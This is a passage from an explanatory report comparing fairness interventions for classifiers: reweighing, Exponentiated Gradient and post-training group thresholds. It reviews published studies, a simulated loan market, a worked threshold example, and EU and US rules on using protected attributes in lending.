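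Angelozzi and Arcolezi removed capital gains and losses from Census Income, grouped ages into five-year bands and reduced countries of birth to continents to make the data manageable for the synthesizers. These changes leave a classifier with less information about income. They used AIF360's versions of all the methods. They ran XGBoost and random forests with default settings, but tuned logistic regression because its first results were poor. Agarwal and colleagues ran their own code and gave every method the protected attribute as a feature.

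The slack and the synthetic data are the most likely causes, since either alone could produce the pattern. Running Exponentiated Gradient at several slack values on both the real and the synthetic records would separate their effects.

### Exponentiated Gradient against a pretrained model

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, August 2026) also tested Exponentiated Gradient on real data, comparing it with the paper's own method, FairTFM, but did not test reweighing. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. The user gives it labelled examples and new cases, and it makes predictions without further training. During pretraining, FairTFM uses a penalty to discourage the network from forming internal representations that reveal the protected attribute. A larger penalty lowers both disparity and accuracy.

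Without correction, the choice of classifier made little difference to the parity gap. Over 120 tasks from US census surveys, the average gap was 10.6 points for nearest neighbours, 10.7 for logistic regression, 11.3 for random forests and 11.6 for XGBoost. The most accurate foundation models had gaps of about 12 points.

They then applied Exponentiated Gradient to XGBoost on 12 tasks from six other datasets, including Census Income, COMPAS and German credit. For each constraint, the table gives the run with the lowest value of the measure that the constraint was meant to reduce. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

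| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, uncorrected | 78.0% | 0.803 | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| XGBoost, demographic parity constraint | 77.7% | 0.695 | 6.2 points | 7.5 points |
| XGBoost, equalized odds constraint | 77.8% | 0.702 | 8.4 points | 8.3 points |
| FairTFM, small penalty | 75.2% | 0.803 | 4.9 points | 5.6 points |
| FairTFM, large penalty | 70.8% | 0.737 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |

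Exponentiated Gradient reduced the parity gap by more than a third and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. This resembles the 2026 benchmark, where accuracy was preserved and disparity fell moderately, but here the training data were real.

Kenfack and colleagues varied what they call the fairness-violation tolerance from 0.01 to 0.90, but the parity gap barely changed, from 6.8 points to 6.6. If this tolerance were the slack, a value of 0.90 would allow a group's selection rate to differ from the overall rate by 90 points. Uncorrected XGBoost would meet that limit, so the algorithm would return it, with its gap of 10 points. They most likely changed Fairlearn's `eps`, which caps the multipliers, and left the slack at its default of 0.01. If so, all eleven runs used the same slack and don't show how far Exponentiated Gradient can move along the frontier.

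A slack of 0.01 should leave a gap much smaller than 6 points. Part of the excess is probably sampling noise, because Kenfack and colleagues average absolute gaps, and sampling noise can only raise that average. The German credit dataset has 1,000 people, so a test set of one fifth has only 200. Overfitting may explain more of the excess, since XGBoost with default settings can fit its training data closely.

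The equalized odds results support this. The equalized odds constraint reduced the equalized odds gap from 9.9 to 8.3 points at best, while the demographic parity constraint reduced it to between 6.5 and 8.3 points. When a model overfits, an equalized odds constraint has little to correct in training, but a demographic parity constraint still restricts the model.

Most of the fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.70 probably occurs because Exponentiated Gradient is designed to output only yes-or-no decisions, not because it reduces disparity. When a model outputs only decisions, its AUC equals the average of its true positive rate and its true negative rate. Uncorrected XGBoost would also lose AUC if it output decisions without scores. The fall therefore matters only to an institution that needs scores as well as decisions.

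FairTFM achieved lower disparity and kept usable scores, but even with the small penalty its accuracy was 2.5 points lower than Exponentiated Gradient's. For the large penalty, Kenfack and colleagues report a mean gap of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A standard deviation that large is impossible over 12 tasks and three seeds if the gaps are never negative. Gaps in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average, which would make FairTFM look fairer than it is.

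A test on incomes in Alabama used Exponentiated Gradient with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and XGBoost gave the best results. With sex as the protected attribute, FairTFM, a pretrained model, matched or improved on all three for equalized odds and equal opportunity. With age, the models trained with Exponentiated Gradient had better trade-offs on those two measures. FairTFM's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation, since the same pretrained model serves every task, while the comparison on 12 tasks required training Exponentiated Gradient 1,188 times.

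### Reweighing with different base learners

Kamiran and Calders tested reweighing with a decision tree, naive Bayes (which treats features as independent within each class) and nearest-neighbour classifiers with 1, 3 or 7 neighbours. On Census Income, their preprocessing methods reduced the parity gap, and reweighing kept accuracy high. However, reweighing gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than preferential sampling or "massaging", which changes the labels of borderline cases. The results were similar on the Dutch census and on Communities and Crimes, where gaps of around 40 points shrank considerably with little loss of accuracy.

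Agarwal and colleagues later found the reverse order for two of these methods. In their tests, reweighing stayed on the Pareto frontier, while relabelling borderline cases often fell off it. Their tests used different base learners, so a ranking of preprocessing methods obtained with decision trees may not hold for logistic regression or boosted trees.

Kamiran and Calders concluded that preprocessing works better with unstable classifiers, whose predictions change easily when the training data change. In a controlled test, they used massaging, which changes some training labels, and varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. With more neighbours, both the remaining gap between groups and the accuracy rose. A neighbour's changed label changes the prediction when the classifier uses only that neighbour, but rarely does when 19 neighbours vote.

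This result does not transfer to reweighing, because reweighing cannot change the predictions of the most unstable version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses only one neighbour. That neighbour's label decides the prediction whatever its weight. With seven neighbours, two heavily weighted positives can outvote five negatives.

Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) give the only detailed figures for reweighing by type of classifier, in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*. They trained five types on Census Income and COMPAS, before and after reweighing the data. The table converts their results to parity gaps in percentage points. A negative gap means the originally disadvantaged group has moved ahead.

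| Base learner | Census Income, by sex | COMPAS, by sex | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 35.8 → 7.1 | 27.2 → 11.9 | 24.9 → −5.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 33.5 → 8.6 | 41.3 → 20.0 | 24.8 → 17.8 |
| Random forest | 37.8 → 13.9 | 37.6 → 16.2 | 15.4 → −14.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.8 → 39.8 | 23.4 → 25.5 | 21.4 → 34.3 |
| Decision tree | 36.1 → 19.1 | 16.4 → 13.8 | 15.2 → 17.7 |

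Reweighing had a strong effect on logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, changed by between −4.3 and +1.5 points. The largest loss was for logistic regression on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, where reweighing also overcorrected the disparity.

The random forest overshot further, going from favouring one racial group by 15 points to favouring the other by 15. The absolute gap was therefore unchanged, even though reweighing had shifted the difference between the groups by 30 points. With naive Bayes, the same weights left a gap of 18 points.

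The last two rows of the table do not show the effect of reweighing. After reweighing, the decision tree has a balanced accuracy of 1.0 in every test, so it predicted every label correctly. No model predicts incomes or reoffending that well for new people. Any perfect classifier has equal error rates across groups, so these results do not support Hastings Blow and colleagues' conclusion that reweighing eliminated the tree's bias on the measures based on error rates. The tree's remaining gaps are the gaps in the labels. On Census Income that gap is 19.1 points, close to the 19.45 that Kamiran and Calders found in the data. The reweighed tree was probably either tested on its training data or given the label as a feature.

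The nearest-neighbour classifier almost certainly ignored the weights, as scikit-learn's version does. On Census Income, its gap and balanced accuracy were identical before and after reweighing. On COMPAS, its balanced accuracy after reweighing was 0.6311 whether the weights balanced sex or race. Two different sets of weights would be very unlikely to give the same figure to four digits if the classifier used them. Something else must have changed between the COMPAS runs before and after reweighing, so the wider gaps are not evidence that reweighing harms nearest-neighbour classifiers.

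The starting gaps on Census Income also need explaining, since they are about twice the gap in the labels. The paper reports the difference and the ratio of the selection rates, which are enough to calculate the rates themselves. Before reweighing, logistic regression predicted a high income for about 50% of men and 14% of women, although only about 24% of the whole population has one. Its decision threshold must therefore have been well below one half. After reweighing, the rates were about 32% for men and 25% for women. The overall selection rate fell from 38% to 30%, so some of the narrowing may come from a different threshold rather than the weights. A fair comparison would use the same rule to choose the threshold for both models and report their overall selection rates.

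### How often mitigation methods help

Results from a few datasets can make mitigation look more dependable than it is. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of cases in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They ran 12 different methods, three of them in several versions, and counted 17 in total. They took ten of the 12 from the list then on AIF360's homepage and two from software engineering research, so Reweighing is included but Exponentiated Gradient is not. They applied every method to eight tasks from five datasets and evaluated the results with 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness.

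| Result | Share of cases | Range across measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance fell significantly | 53% | 42% to 66% |
| Fairness improved significantly | 46% | 24% to 59% |
| Both became worse | 25% | not given |

A case here is one combination of method, task, model and measures. In more than half of the cases, fairness did not improve significantly, either because it hardly changed or because it got worse. These shares pool all the methods, so they are not a success rate for reweighing. They do show that even when a method is designed to reduce disparity, whether it did so needs to be checked.

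Chen and colleagues used so many measures because earlier studies had usually reported one or two, often just accuracy. They give the example of an advertiser who wants to reach people with low incomes and can pay for a fixed number of views. The advertiser needs to know how many of the people predicted to have low incomes actually have them, which overall accuracy does not show. On Census Income, three quarters of the people have low incomes, so a model can become much worse at finding high earners while its accuracy barely changes.

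The most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases, and which method did best depended on the task, the protected attribute, the measures and the type of model. A team choosing between reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient therefore has to test both with the base learner it will deploy. It should also run Exponentiated Gradient at several slack values, including one where its disparity matches reweighing's, and compare the two methods' accuracy at that value.

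## What a simulated loan market shows about the two methods

In a simulation, researchers can set how much of a disparity comes from biased decisions, which nobody knows with real data. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) compares reweighing with Exponentiated Gradient on data from an artificial loan market with added biases. It also adapts both methods to data that arrive as a stream.

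### The applicants and the injected biases

The simulation is an agent-based model, a program in which artificial individuals with their own attributes interact step by step. Each applicant belongs to a favoured or a disadvantaged group, and the group determines the range of their wealth and their chances of having a job, a car or a house.

| Attribute | Favoured group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
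| Wealth | 50 to 89 | 30 to 59 |
| Has a job | 90% | 70% |
| Has a car | 80% | 50% |
| Has a house | 60% | 30% |

Education and wealth determine an applicant's trust, and all three determine financial literacy. Applicants with enough trust join a network, where each has up to three contacts. Their trust then moves towards the average of their contacts' trust, and members sometimes transfer money to each other. Most members come from the favoured group, so the network reinforces the initial differences.

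The simulation scores each applicant and approves those above a threshold, so the label records a lending decision rather than whether the applicant repaid. It then reverses each label with a probability of 5% to imitate recording errors.

Two settings add bias. The first is a score adjustment, β, which multiplies the favoured group's scores by 1 + β and the disadvantaged group's by 1 − β. If β is 0.6, a score of 50 becomes 80 for an applicant in the favoured group and 20 for one in the disadvantaged group. The second is the favoured group's share of applicants. Inácio and colleagues combined four adjustments (0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) with four shares (50%, 60%, 70% and 80%), which gave 16 scenarios of 10,000 time steps each. Even without an adjustment, the groups differ in wealth and employment, so their approval rates differ too.

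Wealth, credit score, education and trust were hidden from the classifiers because these features reveal too much about the outcome or about social class. The list of hidden features omits financial literacy, although the simulation computes it from three of them.

### Batch and streaming versions

In the batch version, Inácio and colleagues trained XGBoost on all the training data at once. They compared an uncorrected model with four others: one with AIF360's reweighing, one with manual weights of 0.5 for the favoured group and 1.5 for the disadvantaged group, and two trained by Exponentiated Gradient, one under demographic parity and one under equalized odds.

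In the streaming version, the data arrived in mini-batches of 100. The base learner was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive and splits only when there are enough of them to support the choice with high confidence. AIF360's reweighing needs counts from the whole dataset, so the streaming version replaced the counts in the weight formula with moving averages that give recent applicants more influence. For example, if each new applicant reduced the influence of earlier ones by 1%, someone from 100 applicants ago would count 37% as much as the newest. The weights can then follow a changing population without a full recount. But a rare combination of group and label may have only one or two recent examples, so its weight can jump. The streaming version therefore kept every weight within a fixed range, though group and label are no longer exactly independent when a weight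 reaches a limit.

Fairlearn's Exponentiated Gradient could not use the Hoeffding tree, so Inácio and colleagues adapted XGBoost to keep the trees from its first fit and append new ones at each update, then ran Exponentiated Gradient on this model. The constraint then applies to each mini-batch separately. If a batch contains 50 people from each group, the gap in selection rates has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so with a slack of one percentage point the algorithm would mostly correct chance differences. The guarantees of Agarwal and colleagues also assume that the base learner finds the best classifier for the current weights, which a model that can only add trees to old ones may not do.

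### The rankings

For each scenario, Inácio and colleagues ranked the five models on two combined scores. The performance score combines accuracy, precision, recall, AUC and log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. The fairness score combines the parity gap and the gap in true positive rates. The table shows how often each model came first and second.

| Model | Batch, performance | Batch, fairness | Stream, performance | Stream, fairness |
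|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 6 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Reweighing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 9 | 6 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Manual group weights | 1 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 7 | 0 and 0 |
| Demographic parity constraint | 0 and 1 | 16 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 and 1 |
| Equalized odds constraint | 14 and 1 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 15 |

In batch training, the demographic parity constraint was fairest in all 16 scenarios, and the equalized odds constraint performed best in 14. Reweighing was second-fairest in nine but performed worse than the uncorrected model in all 16. On the stream, the two constraints were always the two fairest methods, but neither ever ranked first or second for performance.

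In Inácio and colleagues' batch results, the equalized odds constraint usually ranked first for predictive performance. This contradicts their conclusion that mitigation always reduces performance.

### What the batch rankings hide

The next table gives approval rates and accuracy in two scenarios, with the favoured group first in each pair. In the mild scenario, the groups are the same size and scores are not adjusted. In the severe one, β is 0.6 and the favoured group makes up 60% of applicants.

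| Batch model | Mild: approved | Mild: accuracy | Severe: approved | Severe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 63.0% / 14.7% | 93.5% / 96.7% | 75.4% / 5.0% | 93.3% / 94.6% |
| Reweighing | 61.4% / 17.1% | 93.2% / 95.7% | 75.9% / 7.6% | 92.8% / 92.0% |
| Manual group weights | 62.8% / 14.3% | 92.1% / 96.0% | 77.9% / 5.0% | 92.4% / 94.6% |
| Demographic parity constraint | 53.8% / 53.0% | 89.4% / 61.1% | 76.0% / 77.7% | 93.2% / 25.8% |
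| Equalized odds constraint | 61.7% / 15.9% | 92.9% / 96.2% | 75.5% / 5.0% | 93.4% / 94.6% |

In the severe scenario, the demographic parity constraint raised approvals in the disadvantaged group from 5% to 78%, although only about 4% of that group had a positive label. Overall accuracy fell from about 94% to 68%. Most of this loss follows from the labels rather than a fault in the algorithm. Kamiran and Calders's formula for imperfect classifiers gives a loss of about 23 points for closing a 70-point gap when the smaller group makes up 38% of the test set.

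Models that rank first for fairness can also produce very different outcomes. With equal group shares and β at 0.6, the constrained model cut the approval rate in the favoured group from 72% to 9% and raised it in the disadvantaged group from 4% to 24%. It still ranked first, even though this left a parity gap of 15 points in favour of the disadvantaged group.

In the severe scenario, the model trained with the equalized odds constraint had almost the same results as the uncorrected model. Its true positive rates for the two groups were 97% and 45%, the same 52-point gap as without the constraint. Its high performance ranking is therefore not evidence that a model can become much fairer without performing worse.

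Inácio and colleagues suggest that the constraint lowered the favoured group's results to match the other group's, but the favoured group's accuracy did not fall in this scenario. Overfitting is a more likely explanation, because it leaves the constraint little to correct during training. They do not report the rates on the training data, which would settle the question.

Reweighing narrowed the parity gap from 48 to 44 points in the mild scenario and from 70 to 68 in the severe one. It mainly changes decisions about people near the threshold, and there were probably few of them. The simulation reversed 5% of labels at random, so even a perfect model of the approval rule would be right only about 95% of the time. The uncorrected model reached that level in the mild scenario, so its accuracy could hardly improve. Real lending outcomes are usually much harder to predict, so reweighing could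 have a larger effect on real data.

Manual weights left the gap almost unchanged in the mild scenario and widened it by 2.5 points in the severe one. This is expected when the weights depend only on group and a flexible model can tell the groups apart.

The severe scenario also offers little evidence about true positive rates in the disadvantaged group. The published rates imply that only about 20 of its 460 or so test applicants had positive labels, of whom the uncorrected model approved nine. The 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from about 26% to 66%. Many of the 20 labels may also be errors, since reversing 5% of labels would produce about that many positives even if nobody in the group qualified. (The uncorrected model found nine of them among only 23 approvals, which suggests that some were genuine.)

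Reweighing gives positive labels in the disadvantaged group a lot of influence. If the training data had the same proportions as the test data, each example with such a label would have a weight of about 11, whether the label was correct or a recording error.

### Whether the test labels contain the bias

The paper does not specify whether the test labels include the score adjustment, but its published rates make it possible to check. Approval rate times precision gives the share of a group that the model approved and that has a positive label. Dividing this by the true positive rate gives the share of the whole group with a positive label:

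share with a positive label = approval rate × precision / true positive rate.

For the disadvantaged group in the severe scenario, this share is 0.050 × 0.391 / 0.450 = 4.3%. With the same group shares but no score adjustment, it is 16.7%. Adding the adjustment raises the favoured group's share from 59% to 73%. The test labels therefore contain the injected bias, and a model gets higher performance scores for reproducing it.

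This matters most for reweighing. In the severe scenario, reweighing approved about 12 more disadvantaged applicants than the uncorrected model, with no increase in correct approvals. Some of these applicants might have qualified without the score penalty, so part of the apparent loss of accuracy may be a correction. Biased labels cannot explain the whole result, because reweighing also performed worse than the uncorrected model in the four of 16 scenarios with no score adjustment. In the mild scenario, its accuracy for the disadvantaged group was one point lower, a difference of about six people.

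The model trained with the demographic parity constraint would still look inaccurate on unbiased labels. If 16.7% of the disadvantaged group in the severe scenario deserved approval, this model, which approves 77.7% of the group, would be wrong about at least 61% of them. The uncorrected model approves 5%, so it would be wrong about at most 22%. A classifier can't equalise approvals accurately here because the simulation gives the groups very different wealth and employment before any score adjustment.

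A simulation could avoid the problem by recording each applicant's outcome both with and without the adjustment, so researchers could test on the unbiased outcomes.

### The streaming results

The streaming results for the same two scenarios again give the favoured group first.

| Streaming model | Mild: approved | Mild: accuracy | Severe: approved | Severe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 72.4% / 33.8% | 81.4% / 77.5% | 77.1% / 26.3% | 82.6% / 73.7% |
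| Moving-average reweighing | 64.3% / 33.2% | 79.3% / 75.5% | 71.9% / 30.2% | 80.8% / 69.4% |
| Manual group weights | 66.9% / 34.0% | 80.2% / 77.8% | 76.8% / 30.3% | 83.1% / 69.8% |
| Demographic parity constraint | 32.7% / 29.4% | 49.5% / 66.7% | 66.9% / 56.4% | 62.6% / 45.7% |
| Equalized odds constraint | 47.7% / 34.4% | 57.3% / 66.5% | 76.4% / 54.0% | 69.7% / 49.0% |

On the stream, reweighing narrowed the parity gap by 7.5 points in the mild scenario and 9.1 in the severe one. Both reductions are larger than in batch training. This may be because the Hoeffding tree is less certain about applicants than the batch model, so more of them lie near the threshold. Reweighing often ranked second for fairness in batch training, but it never ranked in the top two on the stream because both constrained models narrowed the gap further.

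Manual weights also had more effect on the stream. They reduced the gap in true positive rates in all but one scenario. The gap fell from 13.8 to 7.0 points in the mild scenario, but by less than one point in the severe one. A simple tree involves a trade-off between the groups, and giving one of them more weight can change it.

The low accuracy of the constrained models may come mostly from the learner rather than the constraints. The uncorrected and reweighted models are Hoeffding trees, while Exponentiated Gradient ran on the adapted XGBoost. Inácio and colleagues do not report results for the adapted XGBoost without a constraint, so their results don't show how much each factor contributes.

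In the mild scenario, the adapted model seems to have learned very little. With the demographic parity constraint, it classified roughly 58% of applicants correctly. Refusing everyone would have been correct for about 59% and left no gap between groups, so a high fairness rank is weak evidence for a method when the model predicts this poorly.

To test Exponentiated Gradient fairly on a stream, researchers would need to run the same adapted learner with and without the constraint. They could also measure disparity over a longer window than one mini-batch, so that the algorithm responds less to random variation.

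### How the constraint changed the use of features

Inácio and colleagues also used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to how much each contributes on average when added to different combinations of the others. They calculated these values for pairs of features too, to show which features act together. For one randomly chosen applicant in each version, they compared the uncorrected model with the demographic parity model in the least and most biased scenarios.

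The constraint generally spread influence over more features and pairs of features. In the least biased batch scenario, loan history dominated the uncorrected model but had less influence under the constraint. In the most biased one, however, the strongest interaction between two features remained. These are explanations of individual predictions, so they do not show how the model treats either group as a whole. A wider spread of influence is also not evidence of fairness, because several features can together act as proxies for group membership.

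## Whether adjusting thresholds after training does better

A lender that knows each applicant's sex can reduce disparity without reweighing or Exponentiated Gradient by training the most accurate model it can and then setting separate approval thresholds for men and women. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that adjusting the thresholds of one accurate model did at least as well as every training-time method they tested.

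Theory gives some reason to expect this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites a proof that the best rule under demographic parity, or under equal true positive rates, always consists of group-specific thresholds. When a flexible model uses sex as an input, reweighing has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each sex, so an employer could apply those thresholds directly to an unweighted model.

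### Meeting an equalized odds limit

Suppose the lender's model gives its 200 past borrowers these scores, which estimate the chance of repaying.

| Group | Score | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Men | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Men | 30% | 12 | 28 |
| Women | 67% | 24 | 12 |
| Women | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Women | 22% | 12 | 42 |

A threshold of 50% for everyone gives the classifier from the first section. Its true positive rates are 80% for men and 60% for women, its false positive rates are 30% and 20%, and it makes 52 errors.

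If the lender limits the differences in true and false positive rates to 10 points each, it can lower the women's threshold to 40%. This approves ten more women and raises their true positive rate to 70% and their false positive rate to 30%. The false positive rates are now equal, the true positive rates differ by 10 points, and there are 54 errors, the fewest possible for any thresholds within the limit.

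Exact equality is harder because, at any given false positive rate, the model finds a smaller share of the women who would repay than of the men, so the men's results have to get worse. One of the best solutions leaves the women's threshold at 50% and gives men the women's original true positive rate of 60% and false positive rate of 20%. No single threshold for men produces both rates, so the lender has to approve 12% of men at random, refuse 8% at random and approve the remaining 80% only if they score at least 90%. The men's true positive rate is then 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 60%, and their false positive rate is 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%.

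| Largest difference allowed | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 52 | 74% |
| 10 points | 54 | 73% |
| 0 points | 60 | 70% |

In general, each threshold gives a group one pair of false and true positive rates, and all the pairs together form its ROC curve. Choosing at random between thresholds also makes the points between them available. Cruz and Hardt pick one available point for each group by minimising

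p₀·FPR + p₁·(1 − TPR),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of negative and positive labels, and FPR and TPR are the overall false and true positive rates. Neither rate may differ by more than r between any two groups. This is a linear program, which a computer usually solves in seconds.

### Comparing methods by unprocessing

Popular software for equalized odds thresholds enforced exact equality, while most training-time methods allowed some disparity. Comparisons therefore often held threshold adjustment to a stricter fairness requirement than the training-time methods, and the methods also started from models of different quality.

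Cruz and Hardt dealt with the second problem by "unprocessing" each trained model, including those trained under a fairness constraint. This means choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on disparity. Suppose one model has 74% accuracy and a disparity of 20 points, and a constrained one has 71% and 5 points, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy to only 73%, the first model has the better scores, and adjusting its thresholds to bring disparity down to 5 points will probably also give higher accuracy than the constrained model has.

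Unprocessing hardly changes ordinary models. If a score of 60% means a 60% chance of repaying in every group, the most accurate threshold is the same for all of them:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

When both kinds of error count equally, this threshold is 50%. Unprocessing changed models trained under a constraint much more than it changed ordinary models. On an income prediction task, it gave the constrained models about the same accuracy and disparity as ordinary ones. Their scores were therefore about as informative as those of ordinary models, and the two differed mostly in the threshold used for each group.

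### The results from 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, including income, employment and health coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. The learners were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting. The fairness methods included Exponentiated Gradient, its grid search version and FairGBM, which builds constraints into boosting. They sought to reduce the equalized odds gap between four racial groups. They also repeated the experiment with two groups and added a medical survey, for a total of 11,000 models.

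For each task, they selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, set its thresholds on validation data for a range of slacks, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data. The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals.

The selected model was always a form of gradient boosting, but on three of the five main tasks it also used a fairness method. Two of these models used preprocessing that removes correlations between the features and race, and one used grid search. The study therefore supports setting thresholds last, but it does not show that plain training always gives the best scores. The two-group experiments are also a weak test, because on two of the five tasks the most accurate model already had a gap below 1 point.

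Exponentiated Gradient and FairGBM offered the best trade-offs among the training-time methods. Exponentiated Gradient took about ten times as long to fit as plain boosting on the income and health coverage tasks. Across the other datasets, it and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long. Both were allotted 64 GB of memory, while other methods were allotted at least 16 GB. Adjusting thresholds added little to the time needed for the base model, and most of the added time was spent computing scores.

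Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing. The two preprocessing methods they included gave poor trade-offs overall, but both alter the features, so these results are weak evidence about reweighing, which changes only the weights of the training examples. The argument about computing time also does not apply to reweighing, which needs only one training run.

### Where thresholds can do worse

Thresholds did less well in a 2018 study by Agarwal and colleagues. Adjusting them removed the disparity almost completely, but sometimes produced more error than Exponentiated Gradient did at a similar disparity. One possible reason is that some of the tests used logistic regression, which may not produce good enough scores.

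The theory behind adjusting thresholds assumes scores close to the true probabilities. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where this assumption fails and training under a constraint does better. As an invented example, suppose 90% of applicants are men, half of each sex would repay, and the learner can use only one of two yes/no features. The first predicts repayment perfectly for men but no better than chance for women, so it is right for 95% of applicants. The second is right for 90% of each sex, both among those who would repay and among those who would not.

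Ordinary training selects the first feature. Any rule based on that feature gives women a true positive rate equal to their false positive rate. Exact equalized odds then requires the same for men, which reduces accuracy to 50%. Adjusting thresholds cannot avoid this loss because it cannot recover information that the model has discarded. Training under the constraint selects the second feature instead and achieves 90% accuracy.

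Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cite a result by Globus-Harris and colleagues that adjusting thresholds matches training under a constraint if the scores are multicalibrated. Multicalibrated scores are correct on average within many subsets of people as well as overall. In the example, scores based on the first feature are wrong for women with a "yes" on the second. A flexible model that used both features would not have this problem, which may explain why Cruz and Hardt found no counterexample with boosted trees. They studied only tabular data, so their results may not hold for images or text.

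Group thresholds also require the protected attribute for every decision, which reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient do not. Xian and Zhao's method removes this requirement by training a second model to estimate each applicant's group from the other features. For demographic parity, each applicant's threshold then depends on that estimate, as it does under Exponentiated Gradient. For equalized odds, the second model must estimate group and label together. Errors in its estimates can leave a disparity, and errors in the repayment scores reduce accuracy more when the permitted disparity is small. Cruz and Hardt's comparison does not include this version, so it does not show whether thresholds still do better when the lender cannot use the attribute.

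### Newer evidence

Work from 2026 supports the view that the stage of intervention matters less than the quality of the model. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a post-processing method and a training-time method based on the same reduction as Exponentiated Gradient, neither of which needs the protected attribute at prediction time. They prove that both methods approach the same optimal trade-off as data increase, so any lasting difference has to come from limited data, restricted models or imperfect optimisation. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found post-processing the most reliable approach when models are trained on privacy-protected synthetic data.

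Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to 21 combinations of dataset and model. Adjusting thresholds narrowed the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was initially below 5 points.

Most of the failures with large gaps came from how the gap was measured. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one or two people could determine the gap. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, adjusting thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

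The last case was a random forest that predicted students' results. It fitted its training data perfectly, so its scores on those data did not reliably indicate how it would score new students. Choosing thresholds on the training data widened the gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points, while choosing them on held-out data reduced it to 0.7. It is therefore better to set thresholds on data the model has not seen, as Cruz and Hardt did.

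The failures with small gaps are harder to interpret. For loans to agricultural businesses, the gap between business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points with gradient boosting. But Narla had also told the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, which raised the share of predicted defaults from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business. Larger gaps arise more easily at those rates, so the constraint may not have caused the increase. Narla did not test training-time methods, so these results neither confirm nor contradict Cruz and Hardt's ranking.

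### What the law allows

The law can rule out using a different threshold for each group, even where that would be the most accurate option. The rules differ for testing a model, training it and using it to make a decision about an individual.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. Article 4a lets developers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. Organisations may normally process such data only on narrow grounds. The permission also applies to developers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI, but does not oblige them to look for bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

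The conditions are strict. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Article 4a clearly permits testing by ethnicity under these conditions. Reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient also fit its wording, because they use ethnicity to correct bias during training and do not need it afterwards. Group thresholds fit poorly, because they require each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs, and the article does not specify whether "correction" can include such continuing use. The article also permits only data processing, so a lender that set different thresholds by ethnicity would still have to comply with discrimination law.

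In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, as separate thresholds do. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 even more explicitly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests.

Many lenders think the ban covers use in training, but Black and colleagues disagree. Testing is established practice, but the legal reason for it has become less certain. Lenders have tested partly because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes this doctrine from its regulations under the credit act. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

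The new rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment, so US lenders still can't use group thresholds. It also closes a possible exception. Special purpose credit programs let lenders design credit for underserved groups, but the rule bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the act. If they reject it, lenders could again face claims under the act over disparities they did not intend.

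## Who gains and who loses when the gap closes

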